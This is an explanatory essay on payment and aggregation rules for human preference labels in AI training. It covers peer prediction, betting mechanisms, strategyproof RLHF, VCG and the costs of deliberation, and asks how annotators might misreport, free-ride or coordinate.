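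For careful reading to earn an annotator an average of $5 on a ten-minute label, the developer would need to pay about $16.67 per point. An annotator who did 600 such labels would earn $3,000 on average, give or take $260 through luck. But reading earns much less on close pairs. When considered opinion on a pair splits 60 to 40, careful annotators agree only 52 per cent of the time, so reading earns an average score of 0.02, or 33 cents. The annotator would do better to read the clear pairs and guess on the close ones, which are often the ones a developer most wants labelled.

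### The cost to an honest minority

The last two rows of the table matter more for preference data than for factual questions. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators want health answers to put the risks first and 20 per cent want reassurance first. At $16.67 per point, someone in the smaller group loses $5 on each label if she is honest, even if she has read the answers as carefully as anyone else. She would earn nothing by guessing and $5 by reporting the majority's view.

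If everyone in the minority reports the majority's answer, the labels become unanimous and annotator agreement looks excellent, but the developer doesn't learn that opinion splits 80 to 20. Under Bradley-Terry, that split corresponds to a score gap of 1.4. Training a reward model on unanimous labels will instead widen the gap as far as the training allows.

A developer could compare annotators only with people who share their tastes. It would have to identify those people using data other than the labels it pays for, such as earlier unpaid choices, because otherwise annotators could pick the group that is easiest to predict. The penalty on minority tastes matters less when annotators are supposed to apply the developer's written standards.

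### Rules for comparisons and rankings

The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule also assumes that, before anyone reads them, the questions are alike and unrelated. But comparisons are often related, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu based a payment rule on this. Suppose an annotator says that output A beats output B. One colleague compares a third output, C, with B, and another compares C with A. If A really is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The annotator therefore gains if the first colleague prefers C to B and loses if the second prefers C to A.

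In the paper's model, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and it pays annotators at least as much as any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy. Arranging the overlapping comparisons can take up to six times as many questions. When Chen and colleagues tried the rule on data about sushi and music preferences, honesty paid better than misreporting, although the data didn't fully fit the assumptions. The main assumption is that each person's comparisons are noisy observations of one common ranking. An annotator who wants reassurance has a different ranking, so she can still be paid less for reporting it.

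*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding annotators for plain agreement can work when they rank several outputs. An annotator earns a point for each pair of outputs that she and a colleague put in the same order and loses a point for each pair they order differently. Four outputs make six pairs, so an annotator who agrees with her colleague on five pairs and disagrees on one scores 4 points.

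This works because nobody in the model knows in advance which output will be popular. An annotator who finds A better than B must therefore conclude that a colleague is more likely than not to agree. Some annotators can be much less accurate than others, but they must all be judging the same underlying quality. In practice, an annotator can recognise a reassuring tone and may know that most people like it. She is then tempted again to report the ranking she expects from others instead of her own.

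Where the model does apply, annotators also can't gain by lying when their pay doesn't rise in proportion to their score. Most peer-prediction methods guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that this is enough only if an extra point is always worth the same to the annotator, which isn't the case if she earns a bonus for reaching a pass mark. Under the ranking rule, honesty gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any lie would.

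That guarantee depends on how the developer scores agreement. Suppose an annotator ranks three outputs and believes the order is 1, 2, 3, while her three colleagues each compare only two. Alice compares 1 with 2 and Charlie compares 1 with 3, both accurately, but Bob compares 2 with 3 almost at random. If the developer adds up her agreement with all three colleagues, her honest ranking is more likely to get the lowest possible score than a false ranking of 2, 1, 3. Chen and colleagues fix this by scoring her against one colleague chosen at random.

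### Equilibria in which nobody reads

All these rules have equilibria in which labels carry no information about the outputs. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, if the other annotators always choose output 1, one who reads carefully scores zero, as they do, so she has no reason to be the only one who reads. The honest equilibrium pays more, but annotators will reach it only if they expect one another to be honest.

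Under the ranking rule, annotators could all report the same fixed order. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each annotator, so that always ranking the first response highest no longer produces agreement. In their model, honest reporting then pays the most, tied only with everyone reversing their true rankings.

Shuffling doesn't hide a response's length. Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that annotators may coordinate on signals like this, which take little effort to spot, instead of the quality they are supposed to assess. In the same illustration, if everyone picks the longer response, they agree on every shared comparison and match by chance on half the others. They each score 0.5, compared with 0.3 for careful reading. At $16.67 per point, they each earn $8.33 for a few seconds' work. If one annotator reads while the others pick by length,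 and finds the longer response better 60 per cent of the time, that annotator scores only 0.1. The guarantee that honesty pays best doesn't apply here because it holds only if the considered view is the only thing annotators can respond to.

Golden questions can expose this shortcut, but pay for agreement can't, because everyone who follows it confirms everyone else's labels.

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) try to address careless and dishonest reporting together in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. In their model, annotators choose how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully, under the same assumptions that developers make when training reward models. Separating these choices is useful because an annotator can work hard to discover her preference and then misreport it, or honestly report a first impression.

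They define three properties that a good payment rule should have:

- Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility. As the name suggests, this concerns ruling out equilibria in which annotators answer without informing themselves.
- $\omega$-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, a version of the requirement that honest reporting be an equilibrium.
- Effort competitiveness, which concerns the incentive to put in effort.

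They also propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but a developer shouldn't rely on it yet because they only "hope to prove" that it has all three properties.

### Betting on the average report

In *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025), Camara, Immorlica and Lucier consider people who don't know what they want and must make an effort to find out. Their main application is market research, where a company wants to know how much people will value a new product once they have used it, but has to ask them beforehand.

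The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method is a standard way to ask people how much they value a product. Each person states the most she would pay, and a computer draws a random price. If the price is no higher than her stated value, she buys the product at that price. As in the auction for the plot of land, she does best by stating her honest estimate, but she may not find it worthwhile to improve that estimate.

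One of the paper's examples shows how badly this can go. Suppose, to put it in dollars, that an AI assistant is worth $100 to half the population and nothing to the rest. Everyone sees a free demonstration, which has an even chance of being staged. A staged demonstration impresses everyone, while a real one impresses only the people who would find the assistant useful. Nobody is told which kind they saw, so if people report honestly, those who are impressed report $67 and the others report $0.

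The average report is then $67 after a staged demonstration and about $33 after a real one, while the true average is always $50. Adding participants doesn't help, because they all make the same kind of mistake. The company would do better to ignore the reports and use the $50 that anyone could have worked out beforehand.

Camara and colleagues add a bet in which each participant predicts the average of the other people's reports before reporting her own value. A proper scoring rule pays her for accuracy. The company uses only the reported values for its estimate. The bet rewards people for learning about others, although the company wants them to learn their own values.

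It works because a shared mistake helps to predict what others will say. Someone who was impressed by the demonstration could test the assistant properly. If she finds that it is useless to her, she knows that the demonstration was staged and that other people who relied on it will report $67 as well. If the bet is large enough, learning this makes the test worthwhile. As more people test the assistant, the reports depend less on the demonstration, so there is less to predict and less incentive to test.

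The general argument uses the same idea. Call the difference between a person's true value and her report her error. She can discover it by learning her true value. If her error is correlated with the average report, discovering it would improve her prediction. Let values lie between $v_L$ and $v_H$, let $\lambda$ be the size of the bet, and let $C$ be the covariance between her error and the average report. The paper proves that acquiring everything she can learn would raise her expected winnings by at least

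$$\frac{\lambda C^2}{(v_H - v_L)^3}$$

If this exceeds the cost of learning, $c$, she will learn more. So in equilibrium

$$|C| \le \sqrt{\frac{(v_H - v_L)^3\, c}{\lambda}}$$

and quadrupling the bet halves the largest covariance that can remain.

For the errors to cancel in a large group, they must also be uncorrelated with the true average value. The bet doesn't always achieve this. If everybody stays ignorant and reports the same number, the average is perfectly predictable and nobody has a reason to learn. The paper proves there is always a better equilibrium in which the correlation vanishes as the group grows, so the errors cancel out even though individuals may still be wrong about their own values.

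### What betting can and cannot recover

Theorem 1 of the paper is about estimating averages. With large enough groups and bets, there is an equilibrium in which the estimate is as good as if all participants had known their values and reported them honestly. In every equilibrium, the estimate is at least as good as the best guess from the initial beliefs alone. The ordinary method fails to meet even this weaker standard in the demonstration example.

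For many other statistics, no mechanism can guarantee even the modest standard in all equilibria (Theorem 2). These include the share of people who would buy at a given price and the price that brings in the most revenue. Suppose that switching to a new assistant either benefits everyone by $30, or benefits half of users by $100 and costs the other half $40. People who haven't tried it report $30 in both cases. The average is right both times, but everyone should switch in the first case and only half should in the second. If one person's experience is uninformative about anyone else's, betting on the average gives nobody a reason to find out which case is true.

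This limit matters for reward models because Bradley-Terry models learn from the share of annotators who prefer each output. An average gives that share only if all annotators care equally.

Theorem 3 applies the idea to choosing one of two options for a whole population, such as whether a developer's model should put warnings before reassurance. In a simple version, committee members predict the vote and then cast their own. Ordinary voting gives each person little reason to study the issue, since one vote rarely changes the result. A partly informed voter may vote against her own best estimate, because a tie would tell her something about what others know. Large bets on the predictions give members a strong reason to learn anything that links their own interests to the vote, and after that they can do no better than vote honestly.

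The best equilibrium selects the option that benefits the population most, and no equilibrium does worse than choosing based on initial beliefs. The simple version assumes that everyone has equally strong preferences. The general version is based on a mechanism that lets people pay to influence the result, which would be hard to defend for a public decision.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The group must be very large, its members must start with the same beliefs, and Camara and colleagues put no limit on payments. Suppose values range over $100, learning one's own value costs $5, and the developer wants to be sure that the correlation between a person's error and the average report is no more than 0.16 when each typically varies by $25. The formula then requires a bet that could make a participant's winnings vary by as much as $50,000. Because this is a worst-case guarantee,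 much smaller bets might work in practice, but the developer wouldn't know how much smaller.

The theory also assumes that each participant knows best how much an outcome is worth to her, and that no one else has relevant information she couldn't get. An annotator rating advice about a medicine can decide how much she likes its reassuring tone, but a pharmacist knows more about whether the advice would harm her.

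The mechanism also has to deliver the product or carry out the chosen option. A participant who overstates her value may have to buy something she doesn't want. An annotator who prefers answer A to answer B doesn't receive either one, so she loses nothing by misstating her preference. Camara and colleagues note that rules that rely on payments alone face known impossibility results.

### Testing the bet with annotators

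Nobody has tested the mechanism empirically. In a test for AI training, participants' answers would have to affect what they receive, such as which of two assistants they can use for a month. The participants should be people who would use the assistant, and trying both properly should take perhaps an hour. The researchers could randomly assign some people to the ordinary method and others to versions of the mechanism with different bet sizes.

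They would also need a separate group to use both assistants for several weeks and then state their values, to show how far the earlier estimates were from informed ones. Recording what people tried, and for how long, would help show whether the bet made them investigate the assistants or just guess what others would say.

The test would have to cover many pairs of assistants or settings. If 1,000 people judged a single pair, a misleading first impression could affect all of them, and the researchers would have observed only one shared mistake. Thirty pairs with 50 people on each would be a much better test of whether betting removes such mistakes. The researchers should also check the share of people who prefer each option, because the theory predicts problems there.

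### Making a false report an explicit lie

Even a well-designed rule can have both an honest and a dishonest equilibrium, and wording may affect which one annotators choose. Brown, Park and Velez (2026) tested this in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* with 159 people in a laboratory hiring game.

In each round, two workers privately learned whether they were beginners or experts, then reported their level. The reports determined their pay and tasks. A third player, who made no choices, earned $5 if both reports were true, $3 if one was and $1 if neither was. A beginner's own report never changed her own pay. But if she claimed to be an expert, a fellow beginner could earn more, so beginners did best as a group when they all lied. Honesty was an equilibrium too, but no robust mechanism could produce the honest outcome without also allowing the dishonest one.

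Some groups chose between neutral labels such as "Option A" and "Option B". Others had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". The payoffs were the same, but having to type an explicit lie made the dishonest outcome 39 percentage points less common. Beginners told the truth about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent with neutral labels, and the third player earned 90 cents more per round on average. Another version kept the neutral labels and added an option that made lying slightly riskier. The dishonest outcome became only 11 points less common, which was not statistically significant.

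A developer could try something similar by having an annotator confirm "I read both responses in full, and I prefer this one" instead of just clicking on a response. But the effect would probably be smaller. The beginners knew they were beginners, whereas an annotator who has skimmed two responses may sincerely think she has read enough. The game also had only 13 rounds, three of them for practice, while an annotator might see the same statement 600 times.

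Telling the truth in the game also didn't reduce a beginner's own pay. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, an annotator with the opposite taste would lose $10 on every label in the earlier example by answering honestly. People do sometimes tell the truth when lying would pay more. Brown and colleagues cite a review of 90 papers on experiments in which people privately rolled a die, or did something similar, and reported the result for money. On average, they passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. But those experiments were mostly brief, and annotation can be someone's living. It would be safer to remove the $10 penalty for honesty than to rely on annotators to keep accepting it.

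## Getting truthful reports from annotators with a stake in the result

The annotators described so far care about their pay and time. Some annotators also care how the model turns out. A nurse might want health answers to begin with warnings, and a campaigner might want answers about a new law to favour one side. Both may know which output they prefer and still have a reason to report a different preference.

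### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose three annotators disagree about how much warning a health answer should contain, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a warning in every sentence). Their ideal points are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the developer sets the level at the average of their reports, honest reports give 0.5. But if the developer accepts reports above 1, the third annotator can get exactly the level she wants by reporting 2.1, because 0.2, 0.4 and 2.1 average 0.9.

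Capping reports at 1 keeps the third annotator from pulling the average above 0.53, but annotators still have a reason to misreport. The first wants a lower average, so he reports 0. If the third still reports 1, the second can get her ideal average of 0.4 by reporting 0.2. All three reports are then false, and no annotator can get a result they prefer by changing only their own report.

The median, or middle report, is 0.4 if everyone is honest. The third annotator is above the median whether she reports 0.9 or 2.1, so exaggerating gains her nothing. She can only move the result by reporting less than 0.4, which takes it further from her ideal. A rule like this is strategyproof, meaning that each person does best by being honest whatever the others report. This is a stronger requirement than honesty being an equilibrium, which only means that honesty is best when the others are honest too.

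In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain that every strategyproof rule works as if it gave each participant a menu of results that depends only on other people's reports, then picked her favourite from it. Under the median, reports of 0.2 and 0.4 give the third annotator a menu from 0.2 to 0.4, and 0.4 is the closest she can get to her preferred 0.9. Averaging gives her a wider menu, but an honest report doesn't get her the best result on it.

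The median protects against manipulation only if annotators act alone and each submits one report. If the third annotator opens two more accounts and reports 0.9 from each, the reports are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the median is 0.9.

An annotator who answers comparisons can't report a number such as 2.1, but she can exaggerate her preference by answering too consistently. If she would honestly pick the answer with more warnings 70 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.85 higher than the other answer. If she picks it every time, the gap grows as large as the training allows.

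### One strategic annotator among many

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate a separate reward function for each annotator and then look for the behaviour that best serves the group. It shows that two published methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, can reward annotators for misreporting their preferences.

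One of their examples fits the ibuprofen question well. Suppose one annotator cares only about reassurance and another only about information. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on each quality, while a soothing one scores 0.75 on reassurance and 0 on information. If both label honestly, the balanced answer wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first annotator labels outputs as though she disliked information, the two annotators' reported views on information cancel out, and the soothing answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Compared with honest labeling, she gains 0.25 and her colleague loses 0.5.

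In the worst case, a single annotator can do much more damage. Suppose 100 annotators want warnings, each with a strength of 0.01 on a scale that goes up to 1. Another annotator wants something else, and the only answer that offers any of it has no warnings. That answer also has many bullet points, which nobody cares about. If she falsely claims to care about bullet points with a strength of 1, she matches the other 100 combined, and her answer can narrowly win. The total benefit then falls from about 1 to 0.01.

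Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this only for Pessimistic Social Welfare, and the example requires honest annotators to care very little. A developer could prevent it by rescaling everyone's preferences to the same overall strength, but would then lose information about who cares most.

### The price of a strategyproof rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that making honesty safe can reduce welfare, the total benefit to all annotators. With $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, no matter how many labels are collected.

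The proof treats training on a single prompt as an election in which each possible answer is a candidate. Each annotator values her favourite answer at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. According to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three candidates can win and the rule involves no chance, such a rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets her way. If chance is allowed, the only other strategyproof rules are lotteries over dictatorships and over rules that choose between two fixed candidates.

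Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite tone for health answers, but all have the same second choice, a plain tone. The plain answer is worth almost 10 to the group in total, while each favourite is worth about 1. A dictator and a lottery over dictators both always pick a favourite, so they give about a tenth of the possible welfare. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers will probably leave out the plain one if there are many candidates.

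Strategyproof rules can therefore miss an obvious compromise. The developer could find it by asking how much people like their second choice, but an annotator who admits to liking the plain answer makes her favourite less likely to win. With 1,000 annotators, the bound is 0.1 per cent. A fixed dictator can do that badly even if the other 999 people share a favourite, because she may prefer an answer that is worth almost nothing to them. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance of being dictator will usually choose well if most people agree, and does that badly only if nearly everyone has a different favourite.

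### A median over learned preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this bound by adding assumptions. As in the work on choosing comparisons, an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as warmth or the amount of warning. They also assume that the model can vary each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), then works as follows:

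1. It estimates each annotator's feature weights from her own labels.
2. It puts a margin of error around each set of weights.
3. It works out every median that is possible within those margins, taking each feature separately.
4. It picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

If the weights are known exactly, this amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. For example, the model gets as much warmth as possible if the median annotator wants more of it, and as little as possible if she wants less. An annotator who wants more warmth can't get it by claiming to want less, and exaggerating doesn't help because only the sign of her weight counts. With a limited number of labels, an estimation error can give her weight the wrong sign, so honesty is only approximately her best choice.

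Let $d$ be the number of features, $k$ the number of annotators and $n$ the number of labels from each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two bounds are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{welfare lost} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $\kappa$ is large if an annotator's comparisons give the developer little information about some behaviour the model could adopt. It has to account for every behaviour the model could adopt, because an annotator's lie could lead to any of them. $\kappa^*$ concerns only the best behaviour, and takes the worst value among the annotators.

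Suppose there are ten features and ten annotators, who each provide 600 labels, as they might in the health example. With both coverage terms set to 1, the bound on the gain from lying is 0.13, but the bound on lost welfare is 2.3, which is uninformative if rewards are around 1. Adding annotators reduces the first part of this welfare bound but increases the second. With 100 annotators, each would have to provide 10 million labels to bring the second part down to 0.1. The algorithm may do much better than its worst-case bound, but the result is theoretical and has not been demonstrated on a language model.

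The first part of the loss bound also needs a condition that is missing from the proof, which relies on the median approaching the average as the number of annotators grows. That isn't true if preferences are lopsided. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators mildly dislike a warning, with a weight of −1, and 30 per cent take several medicines and badly want it, with a weight of 4. The average is 0.5, so the warning does more good than harm, but the median stays at −1 however many annotators the developer adds.

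The assumption that features are independent is also hard to satisfy. For example, a longer warning leaves less room for reassurance. The choice between a balanced answer and a soothing one was difficult because no answer scored highly on both qualities.

### What happens when labels are pooled

Most developers pool all the labels instead of estimating each annotator's preferences separately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that pooling implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each comparison it wins. Suppose three annotators rank outputs in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair, B wins seven comparisons and A wins six, so B comes first. But if two of A's supporters falsely label C as better than B, B wins only five and A comes first.

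Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion under different assumptions. They assume that the trained model chooses between two outputs with the probabilities that Bradley-Terry predicts, instead of always choosing the higher-scoring one. Its overall effect on people is then the same as if it picked an annotator at random for each question and followed her choice. Someone who prefers A can't gain by labelling B as better, because whenever her label is followed, she would get the output she likes less.

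This is exactly strategyproof only if the training questions match the ones the model faces in use and each annotator always picks the output she prefers. If she would honestly pick A only 75 per cent of the time, she can gain by picking it every time. Fine-tuning can also push a language model towards whichever output scores highest, as in the Borda example, so the result may no longer hold.

If every annotator is equally likely to be picked regardless of the question, this rule is a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce the rule's average effect to any desired accuracy, so the developer doesn't need to keep a separate model for each annotator. In the worst case, the rule achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, because a majority with a weak preference usually overrides a few people with a very strong one.

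That pattern did not appear in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses (the last from 2,387 annotators). Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare on these data, though some of the AI response annotators were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random. But the study estimates how much people care from how consistently they choose, so an annotator who cares a lot but reads carelessly would seem to care little. The data may therefore understate the losses of people with strong preferences.

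### Charging people for their influence

A developer could instead use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which people report how much they care and pay a charge when their reports change the result.

Suppose Ana would pay $30 and Ben $20 to have warnings come first, while Cara would pay $40 to have reassurance come first. Warnings win by $50 to $40. Under VCG, each person pays for the loss their report causes the others. Without Ana, reassurance would have won by $20, so she pays $20. Without Ben, it would have won by $10, so he pays $10. Cara pays nothing because her report doesn't change the result. She could win by claiming that reassurance is worth $60 to her, but she would then have to pay $50 for something worth $40. Unlike the median, VCG takes account of how strong people's preferences are, and it chooses the option with the highest total value if everyone is honest.

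People can rarely put a price on a style of answer, so *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons instead. A planner wants to divide a task among participants at the lowest total cost, but the participants can't state their costs. The planner asks each participant $K$ comparison questions, chosen by optimal design, estimates everyone's costs from the answers, and applies VCG to the estimates. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes about four times as many questions.

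In a simulation, households adjusted their heating and cooling to help balance an electricity grid. After 1,000 comparisons per household, a household could raise its benefit by up to 0.22 by overstating its costs if the planner paid whatever costs people reported. Under VCG, none of the false reports the team tried gained more than 0.03. At two minutes per label, a person would need 33 hours to make 1,000 comparisons. The simulation also did not involve training an AI model.

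VCG would be awkward to use for AI training. Landolt and colleagues note that VCG payments don't balance and can lose the planner money. Measuring preferences in dollars also gives richer people more influence. Groups can also cheat. Suppose everyone else prefers warnings by a total of $50, and two friends each value reassurance at $20. If both claim $60, reassurance wins by $120 to $50. It would still have won if only one of them had taken part, so neither pays anything.

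Cai and Li consider contracts and performance tests infeasible for anonymous users, and charging them for their influence, as VCG does, would presumably be even harder. VCG may be better suited to a few known organisations. Rawat describes a version by Sun and colleagues that combines several reward models whose owners could gain by manipulating the training. Hao and Duan give more weight over time to the labellers who prove most accurate, but this requires a standard of accuracy, which annotators with different values may not share.

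### Whether real annotators act strategically

The argument that annotators will misreport to steer models rests mainly on their incentives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their labels, but supports this with a theoretical result. Kleine Buening and colleagues say only that labellers might misreport to promote their own views. Brown and colleagues found a lot of lying in their hiring game, but the players knew exactly how the reports determined everyone's pay.

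A typical annotator doesn't know how her labels are combined and has little influence on the result. If she provides 1 per cent of the labels and picks A every time instead of 75 per cent of the time, A's share of the labels rises by a quarter of a percentage point. Her influence is much greater on rare topics. If the dataset contains only 40 comparisons about drug interactions and she labels 30 of them, she can largely decide what the model learns about that topic. Splitting the comparisons on each rare topic among many annotators is an easy way to limit this.

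A developer could test whether annotators are trying to steer a model by telling a random half of them that their labels will help shape a public model, and the other half that their labels are only for checking the software, provided both statements are true. If the first group gives more one-sided labels on contested topics but not on neutral ones, some of its members are probably trying to steer the model. If the first group's labels are more consistent on every topic, its members may just be taking more care.

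### Letting someone else do the thinking

All these rules assume that people already know what they want. When finding out takes effort, one person's best choice can depend on how hard others think. Thompson and Leyton-Brown show this with a two-bidder game in the slides for *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*.

You and one other bidder are in an auction for an item that is worth either 0 or 4 to each of you, with equal probability. Each bidder can pay $c$ to learn her own value before the auction. The winner pays the other's bid. A bidder who hasn't learned her value bids 2, the average. The table shows each bidder's average gain, with yours first.

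| | The other bidder thinks | The other bidder doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| You think | $1-c$, $1-c$ | $1-c$, $1$ |
| You don't | $1$, $1-c$ | $0$, $0$ |

If you think and the other bidder doesn't, half the time you discover that the item is worth 4 to you, win it for 2 and gain 2. The other half of the time you bid 0, so she gets the item free, and it is worth 2 to her on average. You each gain 1 on average, but $c$ is subtracted only from your gain. If $c$ is less than 1, thinking is worthwhile when the other bidder doesn't think, but you would rather she did the thinking.

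The game has no equilibrium in which both bidders make the same definite choice. It does have an equilibrium in which both randomize, each thinking with probability $1-c$. If $c$ is 0.4, there is a 36 per cent chance that both think, which wastes effort, and a 16 per cent chance that neither does.

### Larson and Sandholm's impossibility theorem

In their 2004 paper, Larson and Sandholm ask whether better rules could prevent this kind of behaviour. They consider value-based mechanisms, in which people report only what an outcome is worth to them, and define four desirable properties:

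- **Non-deliberative:** the mechanism leaves people to work out their own values.
- **Deliberation-proof:** in equilibrium, nobody spends effort finding out what something is worth to someone else.
- **Non-deceiving:** nobody gains from a report that would convince others that her true value is impossible. She doesn't have to reveal the value. If it is $100, she can say that it is more than $50 but not that it is more than $150.
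- **Sensitive:** each person can affect the outcome in at least some situations.

The theorem is that no value-based mechanism has all four properties in every situation. The other three are easy to get without sensitivity. If the developer picks a model by tossing a coin, nobody has a reason to lie or to study anyone else's preferences, but the reports don't affect the choice.

The proof uses a situation in which it is cheaper to study a competitor than oneself. With invented numbers, suppose two delivery companies bid for a job. It is worth $100 or $20 to the first and $60 or nothing to the second, with equal probability in each case. The first can work out its value almost for free. The second must spend $8 to plan its own routes, and can't profitably do the job without a plan, but it can find out the first company's value for $2. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the other's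 bid, the second company can do one of three things:

| What the second company does | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 |
| Plans its own routes | $2 |
| Checks the first company's value, then plans only if that value is $20 | $4 |

It does best by checking first, because there is no point in planning routes if it will lose anyway. This breaks deliberation-proofness.

An open auction lets the second company see early signs of the first one's value, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the first company can gain by bluffing. Suppose the job is worth $20 to the first company. If it signals this honestly, the second company plans its routes and wins half the time, which leaves the first with an average profit of $10. If the first company pretends that the job is worth $100, the second gives up and the first gets the job for nothing, for a profit of $20. So the first company has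 a reason to bluff if the signals reveal whether planning is worthwhile, and the second still has a reason to investigate if they don't.

Larson and Sandholm also prove a positive result, a version of the revelation principle. If people can tell the mechanism everything about how they deliberate, including their methods, their costs and the problem they face, it can deliberate for them and charge them for the work. Such a mechanism can get truthful reports from everyone and still achieve any result that another mechanism could achieve in equilibrium. They consider this impractical, and it drops the requirement that people do their own deliberating.

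### Making one offer at a time

Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011) show that the prospects for truthful reporting are better when people can study only their own values and one person's value carries no information about another's. They consider sequential posted prices, where a seller approaches buyers one at a time and makes each a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at a fixed price.

Suppose the bidder whose value is 0 or 4 gets an offer at a price of 2. If she thinks first, she buys only when the value is 4, and gains $1-c$ on average. If she doesn't, she gains nothing on average whether or not she buys. She should therefore think first if $c$ is less than 1, whatever the other buyers have done or will do. She can't free-ride on their thinking, because her own decision determines whether she gets the item.

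They also prove that if the auction involves no chance and losers pay nothing, any rule that gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what others do must lead to the same results as a series of posted prices. A buyer will only make the effort to learn her value if the answer is certain to determine whether she wins. If two people both have high values, only one can win, so the other would have wasted her effort. The seller therefore has to approach one person at a time and move on only if she declines, which means an early buyer may take an item that a later one would have valued more.

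### Which annotators the theorem covers

Neither Larson and Sandholm, who wrote about auctions, nor Thompson and Leyton-Brown apply these results to AI training. Applying them there is an inference, and whether it holds depends on who is answering.

The impossibility theorem largely doesn't apply to an annotator who earns a flat fee and never sees other people's answers. If she doesn't care how the model turns out, she gains nothing by studying her colleagues' preferences or deceiving them. But she also gains nothing by thinking carefully, so the developer still has to monitor her work. Paying her to match her colleagues brings the problem back, because she can then earn more by finding out what they think, which betting designs are meant to encourage.

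Ordinary users have a stake in how a shared model behaves but very little influence on it. Suppose a better style of health answer is worth $50 a year to a user, and her label has a one-in-a-million chance of determining whether the model adopts it. Thinking carefully about that label is worth at most 0.005 cents a year to her, so she will probably click quickly and hope that others are more careful. If her choices affect only her own version of the assistant, she has no one to free-ride on and no reason to lie. This arrangement is the closest equivalent to a posted price, but it doesn't settle how a shared model should behave.

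An interest group has a large stake in the result and may also be able to influence it. A drug company, for example, could pay for a poll to learn how other users are likely to answer, then ask its supporters to focus on the questions where opinion is close. It could also coordinate their labels or open extra accounts, and none of the rules for individuals would prevent either.

The theorem may also apply to a public-input panel. Suppose a developer asks 40 people to study a long briefing and decide how its model should handle medical questions. Each member might leave the reading to others. If the developer publishes running totals, a group that votes together early could persuade its opponents that the decision is already made and the briefing isn't worth reading. If the developer hides the totals, people who expect to lose have a reason to ask around about the vote before they start reading.

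The developer could give each member sole responsibility for a few questions chosen at random. A member would then know that her reading mattered, but each rule would depend on one person's judgement. That may be acceptable for hundreds of small choices about style, but not for an important decision about safety.

The assumption that values are private also fits health advice poorly. Studying other people's values is mostly wasted effort in an auction, but a pharmacist on a health panel may know something that would change everyone's mind, and the other members should find out what it is. The developer should therefore discourage members from trying to predict the vote, but not from learning from each other.

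### When the developer deliberates for people

AI might make a practical version of Larson and Sandholm's positive result possible. A developer could interview someone about her circumstances and values, then have a model work out what she would conclude after hours of study. This could be useful for people who would otherwise answer in ten seconds. But this application is again an inference from the theorem, and it requires trusting several things.

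The simulation has to reach the conclusions the person would reach, without being swayed by the underlying model's biases or its developer's preferences. She may form her preference only while reading, in which case there is no settled conclusion to predict. She also needs assurance that the developer won't alter the simulated answers. An independent organisation could run the simulation, and each person could see and correct the reasoning attributed to her.

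Simulation also doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Larson and Sandholm's result turns a mechanism that already works into one where people report truthfully, so it doesn't fix a bad rule for combining preferences. If the developer averages the simulated views of the three annotators with different ideal points, the third annotator can still gain by telling the interviewer that she wants far more warnings than she does.

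The developer could test the simulation by paying a random sample of people to study the questions properly and comparing their conclusions with the simulated ones. It should check the results separately for people with unusual preferences, as it should when an AI judge fills in labels.

Using AI to make people's own thinking easier is less risky. In the game between two bidders, reducing the cost of thinking from 0.4 to 0.1 cuts the chance that neither of them thinks from 16 per cent to 1 per cent. In the delivery example, if AI lets the second company plan its routes for $3 instead of $8, the company earns $7 on average by planning straight away and $6.50 by checking its competitor first. But if AI also cuts the cost of checking from $2 to 50 cents, checking first earns $8 and is better again. A reliable summary of the evidence gives a panel member more reason to study the question herself,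 while a forecast of the vote gives her less.
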